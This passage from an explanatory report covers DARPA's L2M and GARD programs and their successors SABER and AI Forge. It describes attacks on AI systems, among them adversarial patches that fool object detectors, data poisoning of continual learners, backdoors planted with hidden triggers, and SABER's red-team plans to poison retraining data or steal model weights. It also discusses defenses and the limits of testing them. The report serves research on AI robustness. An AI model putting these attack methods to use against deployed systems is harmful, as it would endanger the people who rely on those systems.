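| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

The drop is partly because the printed patches were smaller. They usually covered about 2% of the image, while the digital ones covered 5% to 25%. Among Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than a tenth of the image, the photographed ones produced the intended object more often than the digital ones (15% against 7%), but produced fewer false objects overall (41% against 80%).

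The photographs also tested the blind attacks that GARD emphasized, in which the attacker has no access to the target model. Photographed patches designed for Faster R-CNN made RetinaNet report a false object 34% of the time, but the object the attacker intended only 5% of the time. A blind attacker could therefore cause errors fairly often but had little control over which errors.

Braunegg and colleagues also trained a detector to find the patches. It reached an average precision of 0.94 on the photographs, but so did one trained on random-noise patches. Both had probably learned to detect bright, busy shapes, and an attacker could make a patch that blends in better. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defenses against 13 attacks and traced the difficulty with natural-looking patches to the data used for the defenses. Adding more varied patches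 to that data improved existing defenses by about 15% in average precision.

*Segment and Complete* (Liu, Levine and colleagues, 2021) describes a stronger defense, which finds a patch, blacks it out and passes the rest of the image to the detector. On COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, patches reduced the detector's score from 49.0 to 14.4, and the defense brought it back to 45.0. These scores give an unofficial GARD figure of merit of 0.88, above the phase 2 target for images but below the phase 3 target. On the APRICOT photographs, the defense reduced the attacks' success rate from 7.97% to 2.17% after it was trained on labeled patches from the same collection.

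Liu and colleagues proved that their method covers the whole patch if its first estimate of the patch's location is close enough and the patch has an expected shape and size. If an attacker breaks either condition, the guarantee no longer applies, though the defense may still work.

### Attacks on systems that keep learning

Nobody appears to have published a test of an L2M system against GARD's attacks. The closest evidence is a small body of later work on data poisoning in continual learning. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, described continual learners as more resistant to traditional poisoning because they keep updating, but this was a judgment rather than an experimental result. The survey also suggested that an attacker could cause lasting damage unnoticed by introducing poisoned data gradually over many updates.

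*Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) analyzes attacks on learners that use penalties to limit how they change, as Elastic Weight Consolidation does. The attacker knows the current model and its data but can alter the data for a task only by a limited amount. The frequency of attacks is central to the analysis, and an attack counts as infrequent if the number of poisoned tasks stays fixed however long the system keeps learning. The theory also distinguishes tampering that consistently pushes the data in one direction from tampering that only makes the data more scattered.

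A much simpler learner shows why frequency matters. Suppose a system keeps an estimate $w$ of some quantity and updates it after each batch of data, whose average is $d$:

$$w\leftarrow w+\alpha(d-w)$$

An attacker who shifts one batch by $s$ moves the estimate by $\alpha s$. After $k$ clean batches, an error of $\alpha s(1-\alpha)^k$ remains. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, twenty clean batches remove nearly 90% of the error. But if the attacker shifts every batch by $s$, the error grows towards $s$. A larger $\alpha$ speeds up recovery but also increases the error each bad batch causes. A frozen system is safe from new poisoning but cannot undo any poisoning in its original training.

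L2M's evaluators found that neural networks do not always recover this neatly, even without an attacker. A poisoned task may also never come up again, so the system gets no clean practice at it. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) deals with attacks on just one task in learners that store no old examples, and its title indicates that the effects can be severe.

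Standard defenses suit continual learners poorly because most assume that an attacker has poisoned only a small part of the training data, so that the bad examples stand out. A continual learner might receive a task in which all the data are bad, and without stored examples it has nothing to compare them with. Researchers had proposed defenses for continual learners, but only against backdoor attacks, in which poisoned data train the model to misbehave when its input contains a hidden trigger.

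Continued learning therefore probably helps when an attack stops and the system then receives clean data, and probably hurts when the attacker can keep supplying data. None of this work tested L2M's own methods. Some of those methods controlled when a system learns, which might have blocked some poisoned data.

### The limits of simulations and known attacks

L2M's scores are averages over many lifetimes. Baker and colleagues recommended at least 11 runs for a reliable estimate. More runs make the average more precise, but they don't measure how a system would handle a task the evaluators didn't include. Siegelmann's objection to relying on programmers' foresight applies equally to simulator designers.

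GARD needed to know the worst case. If $A$ is the set of attacks that evaluators try and $A^*$ is the set of all attacks the rules permit, then

$$\min_{a\in A}\text{accuracy}(a)\;\ge\;\min_{a\in A^*}\text{accuracy}(a)$$

The measured accuracy is therefore only an upper limit on how well a defense would do against the worst permitted attack.

Some tests also made the attacker's job harder than it would be in practice. In one of its image classification tests, Armory created the attacks against an undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. An attacker who knows about a defense can design an attack to get around it, so the defended model's score may be too high.

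Simulated scenes add further uncertainty. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) reports that evaluators in GARD's seventh evaluation added patches digitally to finished CARLA images. The paper's own experiments instead used patches placed inside the simulated scene, where the weather and nearby objects affected how they looked.

More realistic tests can also make attacks look weaker. *REAP* (Hingun, 2023) found that existing patch attacks failed on most images in a realistic benchmark, although they succeeded close to 100% of the time on simpler ones. Adversarial training, which DARPA had suggested as a GARD baseline, stopped almost all of the attacks with only a small loss of accuracy on normal images.

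## What was handed on, and the place of both programs in AI Next

DARPA launched AI Next on September 7, 2018, nearly 18 months after announcing L2M and five months before announcing GARD. Under the campaign, the agency planned to spend more than $2 billion on new and existing AI programs over several years.

### The third wave

DARPA (2018) justified the campaign by describing the history of AI as a series of waves. In the first wave, programmers wrote experts' knowledge into rules. *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* (Highnam, 2019), the Senate testimony of DARPA's deputy director, gave tax preparation software as an example. In the second wave, engineers trained statistical models on large collections of data. DARPA said these models needed a lot of good data, did not adapt to changing conditions, came with few performance guarantees and could not explain their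 answers. It wanted a third wave of systems that would recognize a new situation and adapt to it.

Steven Walker, then DARPA's director, said that a machine's training "must cover every eventuality, which is not only costly, but ultimately impossible." Siegelmann had made nearly the same argument for L2M the year before.

Highnam described three main lines of work: making second-wave technology more robust, applying it wherever it suited, and creating the third wave. In DARPA's *AI Next Campaign*, the agency also listed five areas:

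- New capabilities: using AI in other DARPA projects and automating Pentagon business, such as approving software for use
- Robust AI: finding out how AI systems fail, so that troops can rely on them
- Adversarial AI: dealing with deceptive inputs, corrupted training data and cyberattacks on AI software
- High-performance AI: faster hardware that uses less power, and training that needs fewer labeled examples
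- Next-generation AI: systems that explain their actions and reason with common sense

DARPA did not name L2M or GARD on the AI Next web page, so their places in the campaign are inferred. GARD fits adversarial AI almost exactly, since it covered both deceptive inputs and corrupted training data. L2M's place is less clear. It probably belongs under next-generation AI, but DARPA's examples there were explanation and common sense, not learning during use. L2M better matches the definition of the third wave.

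Highnam's testimony to senators on March 12, 2019 gives some idea of how DARPA's leaders ranked their programs. He described L2M first among DARPA's current programs, ahead of those on explainable AI and machine common sense. He did not say outright that L2M belonged to AI Next, though the campaign covered existing programs. He said machine learning systems are "easily duped" but did not name GARD, which DARPA had announced five weeks earlier. GARD had no results to report because its research was not due to start until that December.

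For L2M, Highnam did have an early result: researchers had solved problems in building and training a self-reproducing neural network, presumably the Columbia network that learned to output its own weights. This was weak evidence for the program's main aim, because copying its own weights doesn't require a network to learn a second task while remembering the first.

### Budgets, and a link between the programs

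In its March 2019 budget request to Congress (*Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification*), DARPA described GARD as "expanding on technical challenges encountered in the Lifelong Learning Machines program." DARPA did not specify which challenges, but data poisoning is a plausible candidate.

The wording is fairly routine, however. In the same document, DARPA described a program on learning from fewer labels as addressing an issue from an earlier data-modeling program, and a program on safe electronic documents as expanding on issues from one on adaptive software. The sentence shows that DARPA presented GARD to Congress as a successor to part of L2M's work, but not that anyone planned the two together. DARPA also seems to have written the entry in a hurry, because in one place it called the program "RAIAD," apparently an earlier name.

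L2M received $19.0 million in fiscal 2018. DARPA budgeted $6.1 million for GARD in fiscal 2019 and requested $17.2 million for 2020. Among programs in DARPA's mathematics and computer science budget that had received nothing in 2018, GARD had the largest 2020 request.

By then L2M was no longer in that budget, because DARPA had moved it for fiscal 2019 to a project on improving electronics once chipmakers can no longer rely on shrinking transistors. L2M shared the project's $51.1 million that year with research on chip materials, chip design and university microelectronics. The move fits Siegelmann's position in DARPA's electronics office in 2018. It also gave L2M and GARD separate budget lines, starting in GARD's first year.

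### What L2M left behind

L2M mainly produced publications and methods, including a 2022 review of biological mechanisms for lifelong learning and the evaluation method of Baker and colleagues. Other laboratories can use that method on their own systems because its measures require only a series of tasks with scores.

DARPA also took lifelong learning further in 2021, when it invited proposals for Shared-Experience Lifelong Learning (ShELL), as Nextgov's *DARPA Wants AI That Can Learn From Others' Experiences* reported. Earlier research had focused on single systems, but a ShELL team would start with many identical agents, put them in different situations and have them share what they learned. DARPA would score each agent on its own tasks, whereas in ordinary distributed training many computers split the work of learning one task.

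The teams had to decide what agents should share or ignore, when they should share it, and where the computing should take place. DARPA offered up to $300,000 for a six-month feasibility study, then up to $700,000 for a one-year proof of concept.

DARPA justified ShELL by citing much the same problems it had cited for L2M, including catastrophic forgetting and failures under unfamiliar conditions. ShELL is also stronger evidence than Highnam's testimony of a link between lifelong learning and AI Next. DARPA funded it through AI Exploration, a scheme for testing risky ideas within 18 months, which the agency had called a key component of the campaign.

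Sharing experience gives attackers a new way to do harm. Suppose someone deceives one of $N$ agents, adding an error $s$ to what it learns. If the agents average their updates, each receives an error of only $s/N$. But if only one agent has encountered a particular situation, the others may adopt what it learned unchanged, giving all $N$ the full error. Agents therefore need to choose what to ignore for security as well as to save computation, although deception was not among the three challenges DARPA set.

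None of this is evidence of military use. Baker and colleagues evaluated their five L2M systems in simulated worlds, and even a successful ShELL project would have produced only a proof of concept.

### GARD's public tools

In December 2021, DARPA released GARD's Armory testbed, APRICOT photographs, toolbox of attacks and defenses, and training material for public download. Researchers from Two Six Technologies, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google had worked on the collection.

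The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox began outside GARD, as a way for academics to share code. GARD's researchers were adding datasets and evaluation methods to it, and Armory relied on it for many of its attacks. The toolbox also covers attacks outside GARD's focus on deception, including those that copy a model or reveal information about its training data.

Google contributed a set of practice defenses that the researchers already knew were broken. Each represented a common approach, and users could try to find out why it failed, then avoid the same mistakes in their own defenses. Draper compared the release to cryptography, where publishing a system lets others try to break it.

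Researchers have used some of these resources. Liu and colleagues, for example, tested their patch defense on APRICOT. Such use is evidence that the resources are valuable to research, but it provides little evidence about whether a military system is safer.

### The transfer to the Pentagon

The evidence of a handover to the military comes mainly from Matt Turek, deputy director of DARPA's Information Innovation Office. At a CSIS event on March 27, 2024, transcribed as *The DARPA Perspective on AI and Autonomy at the DOD*, he said that GARD had built "state-of-the-art defenses" and that DARPA had given some of its tools to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). The Pentagon formed that office in 2022 to adopt AI faster.

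Turek did not name the tools, identify a military system that used them or give test results. He said they "can be customized" for military needs, which leaves open whether anyone had done so. He compared the transfer with an earlier program on manipulated media, whose algorithms DARPA had passed to the CDAO's predecessor to assess and demonstrate. The CDAO may therefore have received GARD's tools to try out, without committing to use them.

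DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* reported from the budget documents that DARPA planned to pass GARD's work to other parts of the Defense Department in fiscal 2024, as the program wound down. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD that year and nothing for 2025. The lack of new money probably reflects the schedule rather than a judgment on the results, since GARD's planned 48 months, counted from December 2019, would have ended in late 2023, early in fiscal 2024.

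### SABER's tests outside the laboratory

A year after Turek spoke, DARPA was still describing a serious gap in the Pentagon's ability to test its AI, so whatever the CDAO had received from GARD had not solved the problem. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian said there was no well-developed way to check AI-enabled battlefield systems for weaknesses under realistic conditions. Bastian managed a new program, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER). On the program's web page, *SABER*, DARPA called the security risks of such systems "largely unknown."

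SABER's red team, a group that plays the attacker, is to test autonomous ground vehicles and drones that the military could deploy within one to three years. DARPA reasoned that most earlier researchers had attacked AI in laboratories, with full knowledge of the model and precise control over its inputs. In its broad agency announcement, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), DARPA treated their results as an upper bound on what attacks would achieve in the field. GARD's tests used only published attacks, so they could underestimate what attackers would achieve.

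DARPA planned two nine-month exercises, each with four week-long experiments. In the first, the red team tries to slow a ground vehicle on its way to a destination. In the second, it tries to stop drones from completing their missions. The team gets no passwords, model weights or preinstalled backdoors, so it must gain access itself. It might break into a data store and poison the images used for retraining, or steal a model's weights and use them to design a printed patch to fool the model. Hacking the steering directly is not allowed, because that would bypass the AI.

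DARPA scores the red team with the formula

$$\text{ARTE}=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

where $P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, and $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The $\theta$ values set how much each one matters. By the last experiment of each exercise, the score should be 40% above the baseline from the first.

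A red team can reach that target without doing more damage. Suppose the three weights are each 1/3, an attack leaves a vehicle with 80% of its normal performance, and the attack's time and cost are both 0.6. The score is 1.5. If the team halves the time and cost, the score rises to 2.14, an increase of 43%, though the vehicle's performance is still 80% of normal. Counting time and cost makes sense for measuring how practical an attack is, but a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a system is more vulnerable than DARPA first thought.

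SABER covers much of what GARD excluded. DARPA is paying SABER's teams to attack military systems in new ways, combining hacking, electronic warfare and physical deception. The two programs share a subject and an office, but that does not show that SABER grew out of GARD, and DARPA did not mention GARD when it announced SABER.

BAE Systems won a $3.9 million SABER contract in February 2026 (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). Lockheed Martin had also joined by March (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning*, 2026). In May, Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. If DARPA's 24-month schedule began with BAE's award, the first exercise would run from about June 2026 to February 2027.

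### AI Forge and the state of both problems in 2026

DARPA has since marked AI Next as complete. On June 1, 2026, DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) announced a program with the National Science Foundation to fund university research on AI problems in national security that companies have little commercial reason to solve. Adversarial robustness is one of its three priorities. The others are interpretability, or understanding why a model behaves as it does, and control, or keeping a model to what people intend.

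One of the 15 research challenges combines the subjects of L2M and GARD. In the accompanying report, also titled *AI Forge* (2026), DARPA called for ways to protect continual learning from attack, though it cited neither program. It argued that periodic retraining is often too slow to keep up with changing conditions, much as Siegelmann had in 2017. It also argued that the benefits of continual learning outweigh the risks, but warned that an opponent could use the stream of new data to degrade a model gradually or plant a backdoor.

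DARPA wants researchers to find ways of removing the effects of malicious data without retraining the whole model, and of proving that a system can withstand slow poisoning. It also wants a way to tell an ordinary distribution shift from an attack. That may be impossible from the data alone. Let $P$ be the distribution of data that a real change would produce and $Q$ the distribution that an attacker produces. For any detector,

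$$\Pr_Q[\text{alarm}]-\Pr_P[\text{alarm}]\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

where the total variation distance $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to the same event. If an attacker imitates a real change closely enough to bring this distance down to 0.1, a detector with a 5% false alarm rate can catch at most 15% of attacks. A better detector would need other information, such as where the data came from.

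Poisoning is also a problem for models that do not keep learning. DARPA warned that a small, fixed number of manipulated files can be enough to plant a backdoor, even in a model trained on a vast collection. The attacker's share of the data therefore shrinks as the collection grows. If 100 files were enough, they would be one in a thousand files in a collection of 100,000, but one in ten million in a collection of a billion. Filters that look for an unusually large group of bad examples would then have little to detect.

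How to test defenses also remains unsettled. GARD set out to build a common framework for evaluating them, but in 2026 DARPA was still asking for one to replace "ad-hoc evaluations." This is partly because the systems and attacks to be tested have changed. GARD's evaluators worked mainly with models that classify or detect things in images, sound and video, while AI Forge also covers generative models, agents that use software tools, and attackers that adapt over many steps. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, an undated page on the program's research forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes.
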